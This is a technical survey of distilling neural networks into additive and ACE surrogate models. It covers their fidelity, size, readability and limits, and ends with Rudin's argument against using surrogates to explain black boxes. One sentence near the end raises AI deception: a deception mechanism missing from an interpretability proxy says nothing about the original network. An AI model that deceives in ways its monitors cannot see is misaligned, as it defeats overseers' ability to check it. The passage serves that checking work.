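| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.470 |

The smallest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and barely changed the error. Removing almost all of the interaction raised the typical error from about $61,000 to about $69,000. Di Cecco concludes that a network needs only a small part of the interactions it learns.

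This result supports additive models more than it supports additive surrogates. The penalised networks are new networks trained on the true house values, not to match the original network. They show that a nearly additive function can predict house values about as well as the unpenalised network, but not that an additive student could match that network's outputs. A surrogate has to reproduce the teacher's interactions even when they are redundant for predicting house values.

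The measure also has a weakness when features are correlated. Two of the four corners combine feature values from different real cases, so they can fall outside the data. Di Cecco nevertheless describes the penalty as applying where the data lie, because both inputs come from the data. For example, the latitude of San Diego combined with the longitude of San Francisco is a point in the Pacific. Some of the measured interaction may therefore concern places with no houses, which would help explain why removing it reduced the networks' accuracy so little.

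Results for individual features fit this explanation. In one run of a two-layer network, the penalty reduced the average Q² for latitude and longitude more than 1,300-fold, but reduced it only sixfold for average occupancy, which had the smallest value before the penalty began. Over 20 runs on four data sets, the rank correlation between a feature's initial and final interaction averaged only 0.25, so the size of an interaction in a trained network is a poor guide to whether the network needs it.

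The penalty improved accuracy on some smaller data sets. On a data set of 1,599 red wines, a penalty of λ = 1 reduced the test error in all ten runs, presumably because the model was overfitting through its interactions. An additive student of an overfitted teacher could also predict the true outcomes better than its teacher, but its fidelity to the teacher would still be low.

### Images and language

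The experiments by Di Cecco and by Tan and colleagues all used tabular data, in which a column such as income means much the same thing in every row. Pixels and words don't have such stable meanings, so an additive student of an image or language network will probably lose much more accuracy. The size of the loss depends on how often the context reverses a feature's effect.

Suppose a simplified sentiment classifier outputs +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and reverses the sign after "not". If "good" and "bad" are equally common and "not" appears independently in half the phrases, this is XOR, and an additive student explains none of the variance. If "not" appears in only 10% of phrases, the best additive fit is +0.8 for "good" and −0.8 for "bad", with an R² of 0.64. The student then has the right sign on the 90% of phrases without "not" and the wrong sign on all the others. No choice of θ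 improves the fit in either case.

An additive surrogate can fail completely on images. Suppose every pixel is black or white, half the images are photographic negatives of the other half, and a network gives each image and its negative the same score. Knowing that one pixel is white then gives no information about the score, because every image with a white pixel has a negative with the same score and a black pixel in that position. All the curves are therefore flat, for any transformation θ of the score and any correlations among the pixels. An additive surrogate would do better on centred digits that are always white on black, since each pixel then has a more stable meaning.

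Besides choosing inputs that already describe the combinations, an analyst can add interaction terms to the student, as in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (2024). A term for "not" and "good" together would fix the sentiment example, but pair terms are not enough when the output depends on many inputs occurring together. For the AND of ten features, adding all 45 pair terms raises R² from 1% to only about 5%.

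## Measured accuracy and size of additive students

No published study appears to have distilled a network into an ACE model and measured the result. *PCACE*, the closest use of ACE, ranks a network's hidden units but does not build a student. Researchers have measured additive students that leave the output untransformed. Their results show how much accuracy an additive student loses on real data, and ACE could do better only where transforming the output removes some of the interactions.

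### The first measurements

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Transparent Model Distillation*, tested whether readable students could replace networks on four tabular datasets. The networks had two or three hidden layers of roughly 200 to 500 units each. One type of student was a sum of curves and *pair terms*, surfaces that give the joint contribution of two features. The other type was gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees. Boosted trees can combine more than two features at once but are harder to read.

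The accuracy measure for the two yes-or-no tasks was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For the two regression tasks it was root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better.

| Data | Measure | Network | Student with curves and pairs | Boosted-tree student | Curves and pairs, trained on the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
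| Bad car purchases | AUC | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Adult income | AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Bike rentals | RMSE | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Store sales | RMSE | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.03 |

The students with curves and pairs matched their teachers in classification but not in regression, and Tan and her co-authors called the results inconclusive. The last column is also discouraging for gaining accuracy by distillation. For adult income and store sales, the same kind of model did better when trained directly on the data than when trained on the network's outputs, and for the other two it did very slightly worse.

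Fidelity followed a similar pattern. For bike rentals, the predictions of the student with curves and pairs had an RMSE of 0.58 relative to the network's predictions, compared with 0.40 for the boosted trees. For store sales, the figures were 0.70 and 0.46. On adult income, the two students were about equally close to the network.

### Results on five data sets

A later version of the same work, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), compared more kinds of student on five data sets. The teachers were the two networks mentioned earlier, the large one with two layers of 512 units and the small one with a single layer of eight. The researchers had tried networks with three or four hidden layers, but these fitted the training data almost perfectly and did worse on new data.

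The table gives the accuracy of the larger network and its students on test data. The first two rows are RMSEs, and the last three are AUCs multiplied by 100.

| Data | Features | Network | Curves only | Curves and pairs | Decision tree | Straight lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| Loan risk scores | 22 | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 | 3.45 |
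| Magic (telescope signals) | 10 | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 | 91.44 | 86.91 |
| Pneumonia | 46 | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 | 79.38 | 82.06 |
| Credit (FICO) | 24 | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 | 78.19 | 79.16 |

For pneumonia and credit, the additive student was as accurate as the network, and a sum of straight lines was nearly as accurate. These are the two smallest data sets, with the most features, so the network may have had too little data to learn interactions that help on new cases. For bike rentals, the additive student's error was about two and a half times the network's. The target appears to be the number of rentals in hundreds, which would make the typical error about 98 bikes for the student and 38 for the network.

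Tan and colleagues built the curves from small trees and from splines, and the results were nearly identical (0.98 for both on bike rentals, 2.35 and 2.34 on loans). This suggests that the choice of smoother for ACE's feature curves would not matter much either, as long as the smoother can follow the curves.

Fitting the curves together matters more. A *partial dependence* curve plots the network's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value in every case. An analyst can compute a curve for each feature separately and add them up. On bike rentals the sum did almost as well as the student, with an error of 1.00, but on loans its error was 4.31, compared with the student's 2.35. This method does not adjust the sum to match the network, whereas backfitting, which ACE uses, corrects each curve for the others.

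An estimated θ would probably have removed only part of the error on bike rentals. One strong interaction in these data is between the hour and whether it is a working day. On working days, rentals peak from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m. On other days, they are low at those times and highest between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. Demand therefore falls between 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days but rises on other days. This reversal fails the rectangle test, so no strictly monotone θ can remove it. A logarithm could still help with other interactions, for instance if good weather multiplies demand at every hour.

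### Teacher error, infidelity and the cross term

How a student's accuracy depends on its fidelity follows from a short calculation. Let Y be the true outcome, T the teacher's prediction and S the student's. The student's error is the sum of two differences:

S − Y = (T − Y) + (S − T)

Squaring and averaging gives

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(T − Y)²] + E[(S − T)²] + 2E[(T − Y)(S − T)]

The first term on the right is the teacher's squared error, and the second is the *infidelity*, the squared difference between student and teacher. The third is a cross term, which is negative when the student tends to depart from the teacher towards the truth and positive when it tends to depart in the opposite direction. If the teacher's prediction were exactly the conditional expectation of Y given the features, the cross term would be zero, because only noise would remain in T − Y.

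Tan and colleagues reported the numbers needed to calculate the cross term for several regression teachers. The table gives squared errors. The cross terms are approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over several runs.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's error | Infidelity | Cross term | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bike rentals, large network, curves only | 0.14 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
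| Bike rentals, small network, curves only | 0.36 | 0.41 | +0.23 | 1.00 |
| Loans, large network, curves only | 3.65 | 3.03 | −1.15 | 5.52 |
| Loans, small network, curves only | 7.34 | 1.32 | −0.71 | 7.95 |
| Store sales, curves and pairs | 1.30 | 0.49 | −0.35 | 1.44 |
| Store sales, boosted trees | 1.30 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 1.30 |

For the large bike-rental network, the cross term is close to zero, so nearly all of the student's extra error is infidelity. The network had learned real interactions that the additive student could not reproduce.

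A plausible explanation for the positive cross term is that the small network learned only part of an interaction. Suppose the true function is a sum of curves plus an interaction r, and the network has learned the curves and half of r. Its predictions are then off by −r/2. An additive student cannot represent the half that the network learned, so its predictions differ from the network's by another −r/2. The two errors have the same sign, so the cross term is positive. This also explains why the students of the large and small networks had such similar errors, 0.98 and 1.00. Both students were close to the same sum of curves, although the networks themselves had errors of 0.38 and 0.60.

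Overfitting would produce a negative cross term. If the network has added a spurious interaction to the true function, an additive student that leaves it out moves closer to the true function. In the loan data, this recovered more than a third of the accuracy that the student would otherwise have lost through infidelity to the network.

With the boosted trees for store sales, the cross term cancels the infidelity completely. The student and the network both had an RMSE of 1.14, but their predictions differed by 0.46. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of fidelity. If the teacher's RMSE is t and the student's is s, the RMSE between them can be anything from |s − t| to s + t. For bike rentals, this places the difference between the student and the large network between 0.60 and 1.36. The measured difference was 0.92.

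The simulation in which Tan and colleagues trained a network on an exact sum of curves provides a check on this reasoning. The network's error was 0.14, and its additive student's was 0.12. When the true function is additive and the student is the best additive approximation to the network, the student can only remove spurious interactions, and the formula reduces to

student's error² = teacher's error² − infidelity

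The student and its network differed by 0.07 to 0.08, so the student's predicted error is √(0.14² − 0.075²) ≈ 0.12, which matches the observed error. An additive model trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02, so going through the network was a poor way to fit an additive function. The student still reproduced the errors in the network's curves.

The decomposition holds only for squared error. AUC depends on how a model ranks the cases, so it can't be decomposed this way, and a student can have the same AUC as its teacher even when their logits differ. For the small pneumonia network, the additive student's logits differed from the network's by 0.30, or about 7 percentage points near a probability of one half.

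RMSEs are also hard to compare across data sets because they depend on the units of the output. Ferrere and colleagues instead score a decomposition by the share of the trained model's variance that it reproduces, and they apply this measure to both neural networks and boosted trees. In the simulation with three added interactions, the additive students' RMSE rose to 0.35. But the simulated function's formula implies a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the students still reproduced about 98% of the variance.

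### Adding pair terms

The most direct way to recover accuracy is to add terms for pairs of features. On bike rentals, pair terms cut the student's error from 0.98 to 0.60, closing 74% of the gap to the network in squared error. On loans, they cut it from 2.35 to 2.13, closing 53% of the gap. If the cross term for bike rentals is again close to zero, the student's predictions still differ from the network's by about 0.46, half as much as before.

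Pair terms made no measurable difference on the other three data sets. For pneumonia and credit, there was no lost accuracy to recover. The Magic result is more puzzling, because the network scored 94.06 and a decision tree reached 91.44, while the student stayed at 90.75 with or without pairs. The Magic data evidently contain some useful interactions, but these may involve more than two features, or the procedure for selecting pairs may have missed them.

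The bike data also contain a three-way interaction. Tan and colleagues found that the effect of the hour depends jointly on the temperature and whether it is a working day. Pair terms cannot fully represent this interaction.

Choosing pairs matters because their number grows quickly, from 66 for 12 features to 1,035 for 46. *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data* starts from the functional ANOVA of a classifier's logit and keeps only the terms with one or two features. It then fits a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these terms. The penalty sets the weights of the least useful terms to exactly zero. The method computes the terms in two ways, by holding the remaining features at a fixed reference point and by averaging over their whole range with equal weight. Using a reference point takes fewer queries to the network, but the terms then describe the network's behaviour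 around that point and may differ around another.

*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Köhler and colleagues, final version 2025) addresses the problem that the same function can be split into curves and surfaces in several ways. To build their surrogate, Köhler and colleagues fit small neural networks for the curves and surfaces to the black-box model's predictions, then adjust the terms so that the main effects account for as much as possible. They call this property *stacked orthogonality*.

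Moving part of a surface into a curve leaves the sum unchanged, so it makes the student easier to read without making it more accurate. If the curves already contain everything that curves can explain, the analyst can also delete the surfaces and see how much fidelity each level of detail adds. Köhler and colleagues applied the method to the biological condition of streams in the Chesapeake Bay watershed in the United States and judged the results plausible. That judgement concerns the shape of the effects, which could look plausible even if the surrogate's fidelity were fairly low.

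ACE can include a pair term without changing the algorithm if both features are discrete. The analyst combines them into one categorical feature with values such as "8 a.m. on a working day", and ACE assigns a score to each of the 48 combinations of hour and day type. For two continuous features, ACE would need a two-dimensional smoother, or the analyst would have to bin each feature first.

### Splitting the input space

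An analyst can also divide the inputs into regions and fit a separate additive student in each. Here are invented bike rentals, in hundreds, for four equally common situations:

| | 8 a.m. | 1 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working day | 6 | 3 |
| Day off | 1 | 5 |

The best additive fit has an hour curve that rises by 0.5 from morning to afternoon, but demand actually falls by 3 on working days and rises by 4 on days off. All four predictions are off by 1.75. After a split by type of day, each region has its own hour curve and the fit is exact.

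When the interacting features are continuous, a few splits help a lot. For the product x₁x₂ with inputs between −1 and 1, an additive student fitted to the whole range explains none of the variance. If the analyst cuts the range of x₁ into m equal strips and fits an additive student in each, the unexplained share falls to 1/m². The students explain 75% of the variance with two strips, 94% with four, and 99% with ten.

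ACE does better than an ordinary additive student if the analyst splits both inputs at zero. The product then keeps the same sign within each of the four regions, which restores the sign that ACE lost when it fitted the whole range at once. Within each region, the logarithm of the product's absolute value is a strictly monotone transformation of the product and exactly additive in the inputs, so four ACE models reproduce the product perfectly. Four ordinary additive students in the same regions would explain 94% of its variance.

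Splitting can reduce accuracy on real data. A decision tree is the extreme case, predicting a single constant in each of many regions. In the results of Tan and colleagues, the tree matched the student with pair terms on bike rentals and did better than any other student on Magic. But it was less accurate than the plain additive student on loans and on both small data sets, and on the small ones it was also less accurate than a sum of straight lines. Each region contains only a fraction of the cases, so its estimates are less reliable. An analyst who can query the teacher at new inputs could reduce this problem by generating more points for the small regions.

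*Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* (2021) fits a linear model in each region and uses a trained network to guide the fit. The network serves as a proxy for the best possible prediction function, which the data show only through noise. The method lets an analyst trade interpretability against accuracy, and in the experiments the resulting models fall between a single linear model and the network on both measures. No one seems to have tried replacing the linear models with ACE curves, which would probably need fewer regions for the same fidelity because a curve can bend where a linear model needs a new region.

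### Curves that depend on context

Splits create jumps at the boundaries between regions. A student can avoid them by mixing several additive models with weights that change gradually:

prediction = w₁(x)m₁(x) + w₂(x)m₂(x) + …

Each m is an additive model with its own curves, and the weights add up to 1 at every input. For bike rentals, one model might describe commuting and another leisure trips. On a working day in summer, the weights could be 0.8 and 0.2, and the hour curve for that day would be 0.8 times the commuting curve plus 0.2 times the leisure curve. A plot can show the range of possible curves for each feature as a band. If the band is narrow, context hardly matters for that feature, and a single curve is enough.

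However, the weights alone can reproduce the teacher's output. Suppose one model always predicts the teacher's lowest output and the other always predicts its highest, so all their curves are flat. If the teacher's output at some input is 70% of the way from lowest to highest, the weights 0.3 and 0.7 reproduce it exactly. Unrestricted weights can do this at every input, so the student can have perfect fidelity even when its curves don't explain how the teacher's output depends on the input.

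The weights therefore have to be simple enough to read. They could depend on one or two features, or change only slowly. Either restriction loses some fidelity, and the analyst needs to report the weights along with the curves.

### A separate student for each case

A student that needs to be right only near one input has an easier task. Near a point (a, b), the product x₁x₂ equals

ab + b(x₁ − a) + a(x₂ − b) + (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b)

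The first three terms are additive, and the last is the interaction. Within 0.1 of the point in each direction, the interaction has a root-mean-square size of 0.0033, a hundredth of its size over the whole range from −1 to 1. An additive student explains more than 99% of the local variance around (0.5, 0.5), but around (0, 0) the second and third terms vanish and it explains none, however small the neighbourhood. An additive student can therefore have a low error in a small region just because the teacher's output hardly varies there.

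Tan and colleagues measured the accuracy of *Shapley values*, a local method that divides the network's prediction for a single case into one contribution per feature. Each case's own contributions predicted bike rentals with an error of 0.37 and loan scores with an error of 1.99. Averaging the contributions into one curve per feature raised the errors to 1.02 and 5.10.

The local figures nearly equal the network's errors of 0.38 and 1.91 because the contributions for each case add up to the network's prediction by construction. So they are not evidence that a small model can replace the network. The method must query the network many times for every new case, and the contribution of a given feature value changes from one case to the next. For 17,000 bike records with 12 features, the explanation consists of 204,000 numbers, which is nearly the size of the network.

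A local ACE student would gain very little from estimating the output transformation θ, because a smooth θ is almost a straight line over a small enough region. Estimating it could still make the fit less stable.

### Comparing sizes

A network's size is easy to calculate. With 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output, it has

(20 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 256 + 256) + (256 + 1) = 71,425

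weights and biases. An ACE student for the same inputs has 20 feature curves and θ. If the analyst stores each curve as its heights at 20 evenly spaced points, or *knots*, the whole student takes 21 × 20 = 420 numbers, plus the two ends of each variable's range. That is about 170 times smaller. In the usual four-byte format, the curves fit into 1.7 kilobytes and the network needs about 286.

The methods for recovering accuracy quickly use up the difference:

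| Model with 20 features | Numbers to store |
| --- | --- |
| ACE student, 5 knots per curve | 105 |
| ACE student, 20 knots per curve | 420 |
| Four regions with an ACE student in each | 1,680, plus the splitting rules |
| ACE student with 10 pair terms on 20 × 20 grids | 4,420 |
| Network with two hidden layers of 256 units | 71,425 |
| ACE student with all 190 pair terms | 76,420 |

With every pair term included, the student is larger than the network. Coarser grids would reduce its size, since 190 grids of 5 × 5 need only 4,750 numbers, but a reader would still have to interpret 190 surfaces. Three-feature terms are impractical at the original resolution, because 1,140 triples with 8,000 cells each would take over nine million numbers.

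Tan and her colleagues' additive students are sums of many boosted trees, but they are smaller than the number of trees suggests because each tree uses only one feature. All the trees for the hour of the day, for example, add up to a single table with at most 24 entries, however many trees there are.

A small number of parameters does not make a model readable. The small network in the same experiments is hard to read, even though it has 12 inputs, eight hidden units and 113 parameters. That is less than half of the 240 numbers in an additive student with 20 knots per curve. (The network's count assumes one input per feature and would be higher if some features take several.) Yet the network predicted bike rentals with an error of 0.60, against 0.98 for the large network's additive student, and it beat every student on the Magic data with an AUC of 92.52.

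A small network can therefore be the better student if the aim is to save memory. Each of its hidden units combines all the features, so a few parameters can represent many interactions at once, but no single parameter has a meaning that a reader could use. An additive student stores its parameters in a form that a person can plot.

The additive student is also faster. The network with 71,425 parameters performs about 71,000 multiplications per prediction. An ACE student looks up 20 points on curves, adds them and inverts θ, which takes a few hundred operations at most. The difference hardly matters on a modern computer unless there are very many predictions.

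### Fewer curves and simpler curves

A reader may prefer a student with fewer or plainer curves, even if it has somewhat lower fidelity. For bike rentals, Tan and colleagues measured the student's error with different numbers of features. It was 0.98 with all 12, 1.07 with five, and 1.14 with only the hour and the temperature. Dropping ten of the 12 curves therefore reduced accuracy much less than leaving out the pair terms did.

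Replacing the curves with straight lines was more damaging. A linear student restricted to two features had an error of 1.54, compared with 1.14 for the student with two curves. With all the features, using lines raised the error from 0.98 to 1.39 on bike rentals and from 2.35 to 3.45 on loans, though the linear students may also have left out some features. On credit and pneumonia, the change made almost no difference, and Tan and colleagues noted that many of the credit curves were nearly straight.

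Between a full curve and a single line, a curve made of a few line segments may be enough. Take a parabola over a symmetric range, with the feature spread evenly. If m line segments of equal length along the axis approximate it as well as possible, they lose a share 1/m⁴ of the curve's variance:

| Segments | Share of the curve's variance lost |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 1.2% |
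| 4 | 0.4% |

A curve with m segments can change direction at most m − 1 times, so a curve with a morning peak, a midday dip and an evening peak needs at least four. With three segments, the plot would omit one of the two rush-hour peaks.

How much a simplification matters depends on how good the original student was. If the curves are the best additive approximation to the teacher, with no output transformation, the squared error from simplifying them adds to the infidelity, just as estimation error adds to the error caused by the additive form.

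For the large bike-rental network, the full student differed from the network by 0.92. A simplification that changes the student's predictions by 0.2 on average would raise this only to √(0.92² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94. For a student that differed by 0.21, the same simplification would raise the difference to 0.29. An additive student that misses large interactions may as well have simple curves, because fine detail adds little to its fidelity.

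Small errors in many curves accumulate. If the features are independent and each of 20 simplified curves is off by 0.05, their sum is off by 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22. With ACE, θ needs more care than the feature curves, because inverting it magnifies errors where it is nearly flat. It makes sense to keep more knots in those regions or to leave θ unsimplified.

### How well people can use the students

Tan and colleagues tested whether people could work with the student models, which parameter counts and errors do not show. They recruited 50 people who had studied machine learning or were doing doctorates in science and engineering, and each answered questions about one student model of the bike-rental network. In the first stage, 24 participants saw either an additive student with five curves (error 1.07) or a decision tree of depth four that used the same five features (error 1.16).

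| Task | Five curves | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked the two most important features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Mentioned commuting or rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Worked out how a temperature change affects the prediction | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The groups were small, so the closer comparisons mean little, but the difference in describing the hourly pattern is more convincing. Three quarters of those who saw the curves noticed the morning and late-afternoon peaks, and none of those who saw the tree did. A tree of depth six, with 64 leaves, came close to the full additive student's accuracy, at 1.0. Storing its splits and predictions takes about 190 numbers, fewer than 12 curves with 20 knots each would need, but the researchers found the tree hard to read even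 on a screen.

Simpler students made some tasks easier but left out more detail. Everyone who saw a tree of depth two could work out the effect of the temperature change, as could 83% of those who saw a linear student with two features. But everyone who saw the linear student described demand as simply rising with the hour, because a straight line cannot show a peak.

The curves worked least well for calculating the effect of a change. A third of the people with five curves got it right, and 14% of those with two, although the task only requires reading two heights from one plot and subtracting. It would be harder with an ACE student, because the reader would have to add up all the curves and convert both sums back through θ before subtracting.

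## Whether the surrogate describes the network

Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate to a network that scores loan applicants, and the curve for income rises up to 40,000 and then levels off. A reader might conclude any of three things from the plot:

| Claim | What it means for income | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | The income curve and the other curves together give roughly the network's score | Both models' outputs on new cases |
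| Response | Raising an applicant's income from 30,000 to 40,000 would raise the network's score by the amount on the plot | The network's output before and after a change to income alone |
| Computation | The network itself works out a contribution from income that levels off at 40,000 | Measurements and changes inside the network |

The prediction claim is about fidelity, and the other two are about faithfulness. Researchers often have evidence only for the prediction claim. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists 34 papers under a test that compares the surrogate's outputs with the black box's. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) describes 8,922 proxy models, one per medical code, as "faithful by design" because they were trained to match an existing model's outputs. In the terms used here, this training is a reason to expect fidelity.

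Even the claim that a surrogate predicts the network's output holds only for cases like the ones in the test. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California house values from the middle 80% of the income distribution and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's output. The surrogate explained about 65% of the variance of that output in the same income range, but only 29% in the lowest tenth of incomes.

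In the highest tenth, fidelity was again about 65%, but the surrogate predicted the true values better than the network did, with an error of about 0.84 against 0.93. The network had been clearly better in the middle range, and fidelity did not reflect this reversal.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss what makes the network accurate. On medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in the actual costs, and a linear regression fitted directly to them explained 78%.

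### Features that carry the same information

The response claim can fail when two features are copies of each other, like floor area and the number of rooms in the earlier example. If a network's output is exactly x₂ and x₁ equals x₂ at every query point, the query points determine only the sum of the two curves. A student can then assign the whole effect to either feature, or even have the curves 5x₁ and −4x₂.

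Statisticians call this problem *concurvity*. It occurs when curves that are not all zero add up to zero in every case. An analyst can then add any multiple of those curves to the student without changing any prediction. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites a 1989 result by Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani that, for a common type of additive model, the curves are unique if there is no concurvity.

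Near copies of a feature can cause almost as much trouble as exact copies, even though the best curves are then unique. With exact copies and exact averages, ACE gives the whole effect to whichever feature it updates first, because nothing is left for the other to explain. Suppose instead that the features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99, the network still uses only x₂, and ACE updates x₁ first. After one pass, the x₁ curve has a slope of 0.99 and the x₂ curve has a slope of 0.02. R² is already 0.98, and the next pass raises it by less than 0.001. The two curves become equally steep after about 35 passes, and the x₁ curve takes many more to flatten out. An analyst who stops when R² settles will therefore credit x₁, which the network doesn't use.

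A table of correlations between features may not reveal the problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken et al., 2023) gives the example of a normally distributed feature and its absolute value. The two are uncorrelated, but an additive model can transform the first into a copy of the second. When the target was the absolute value, the fitted curves for the two features had a correlation of 0.92.

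Siems and colleagues added a penalty on correlations between the curves, which makes a model easier to read. It brought this figure down to −0.03. They also tested the penalty on two linearly related features, of which only one determined the target, and refitted the model from 40 random starting points. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the penalised model usually selected the right one. When they were identical, it selected either one, because nothing in the data distinguished them.

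Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, reviewed several ways in which additive models with different curves can make the same or nearly the same predictions. ACE already rules out vertical shifts between curves, but not concurvity. In one of their simulations, the target depended directly on three features, X₁, X₅ and X₆, but X₅ was roughly the square of another feature, X₃. They fitted models to different sets of features:

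| Features in the model | Error on test data |
| --- | --- |
| All seven | 0.521 |
| X₁, X₅ and X₆ | 0.528 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₆ | 0.539 |

The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.01, so it is hard to tell the right set of features from the wrong one by test error. Zhang and colleagues call for "restraint" in describing additive models as interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. They suggest showing experts several well-fitting models instead of one.

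Their warning about models fitted to data also applies to surrogates. However, an analyst who can query the network has the extra option, described earlier, of using artificial inputs in which the two features no longer rise together.

Without such queries, the reader can still trust the combined effect of the two features when they change together as they do in the data, but can't tell from the curves how much of that effect comes from each feature.

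### Curves that depend on the population

The response claim can also fail when the features are completely independent. Let a network output 1 if an applicant has missed a payment (x₁ = 1) and has no savings (x₂ = 1), and 0 otherwise, so that y = x₁x₂. With a linear θ, the fitted effect of a missed payment is the difference between two averages:

E[y | x₁ = 1] − E[y | x₁ = 0] = P(x₂ = 1)

The effect of a missed payment on the plot is therefore the share of applicants without savings. If half the applicants have missed a payment, the results for three populations are:

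| Share without savings | Fitted effect of a missed payment | Fidelity R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The network is the same in every row. For any one applicant, a missed payment changes its output by either 1 or 0, never by 0.9 or 0.1. The curve correctly summarizes the average response in the query population but is a poor guide to any other population. If the analyst fits the student where 90% of applicants have no savings and uses it where 10% have none, the student's squared error is nearly four times that of a constant prediction.

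Like simplified models in general, the surrogate depends on the population it is fitted to. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) showed that the best-fitting slopes of a linear regression depend on the distribution of the inputs when the true relationship is not linear. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) adds that the slopes depend on it only in that case, and defines a model as well specified if changing the input distribution leaves its parameters unchanged. By the same reasoning, if a network is exactly additive and there is no concurvity, every population that covers the same range gives the same curves, apart from vertical shifts.

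Buja and colleagues also found that the slopes vary from sample to sample even when the outcomes contain no noise, because each sample contains a different mix of inputs. A surrogate's curves vary for the same reason. In the loan example with a share of 0.5, a student fitted to 100 query points has a standard error of about 0.05 on the effect of a missed payment, even though the network is deterministic.

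Two networks can respond differently to an input and still have the same curve for it. In their simulations, Tan and colleagues started with a sum of curves in which x₂ appeared only as x₂³, then added interactions, including the product x₁x₂. The student's curve for x₂ did not change, because the product averages out. The curve is flat near x₂ = 0 in both cases, but once the product is added, raising x₂ there increases the output when x₁ is positive and reduces it when x₁ is negative.

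If the features are independent and θ is linear, a fully converged student supports a weaker version of the response claim, that its curves show the network's average response in the query population. Even this version can fail when features are dependent, as they are in most real data. When θ is estimated, the average response on the transformed scale can also differ from the average response in the original units.

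### How the network computes

No comparison of outputs can establish the computation claim. For positive inputs, the product x₁x₂ can be computed in at least two ways:

x₁x₂ = exp(log x₁ + log x₂)

x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) / 4

Suppose one network follows the first formula and another follows the second. Their outputs are identical, so ACE fits the same student to both, and all of its curves are logarithms. These curves happen to match the first network's computation but are unrelated to the second's. An analyst who sees only the inputs and outputs can't tell which network is which.

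Tan and colleagues did not make this claim for their own student models. They expected the curves for an accurate network to match the true function, regardless of how the network used the features internally.

In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) argued that what a mimic model shows always differs from the network's actual mechanism, because the mimic is simpler. They proposed an exact alternative for networks whose units compute piecewise-linear functions. Once we know which linear piece each hidden unit is using, the network up to its final softmax is a single linear function of its input. The network is therefore equivalent to a collection of linear classifiers, each covering one region of the input space.

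Their method uses the network's weights, which a surrogate does not use, and it has no approximation error. But the result may be too large to read. If each unit has two pieces, eight hidden units allow up to 256 combinations and 512 allow up to 2⁵¹², although most of these may never occur.

Even a surrogate fitted to the network's internal activations may not describe the network accurately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses proxy models that reconstruct these activations from more interpretable features, and warns that the proxies may contain mechanisms the original lacks. A researcher who finds no mechanism for deception in the proxy has learned only that the proxy lacks one. The survey suggests treating the proxy's features as a hypothesis about the network's internal variables and testing whether the two correspond causally. For an ACE student, this would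 mean finding something inside the network that corresponds to φ(income), changing it, and checking that the output changes as the student predicts.

### Replacing the network instead of explaining it

Some researchers think analysts should never use surrogates to justify important decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong for some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who may have no way of knowing.

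Rudin also pointed out that a close mimic may rely on different features from the original. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replied that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't fit a nonlinear effect of age, so it could use race to make up part of the difference.

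This is the same weakness that concurvity causes, and a student model of the wrong form makes it worse. Rudin proposed calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. In most cases, those terms would fit the evidence for an ACE student.

Her alternative is to fit an interpretable model directly to the data. She argued that this often loses no accuracy when the features are meaningful. A three-rule model using age, sex and the number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

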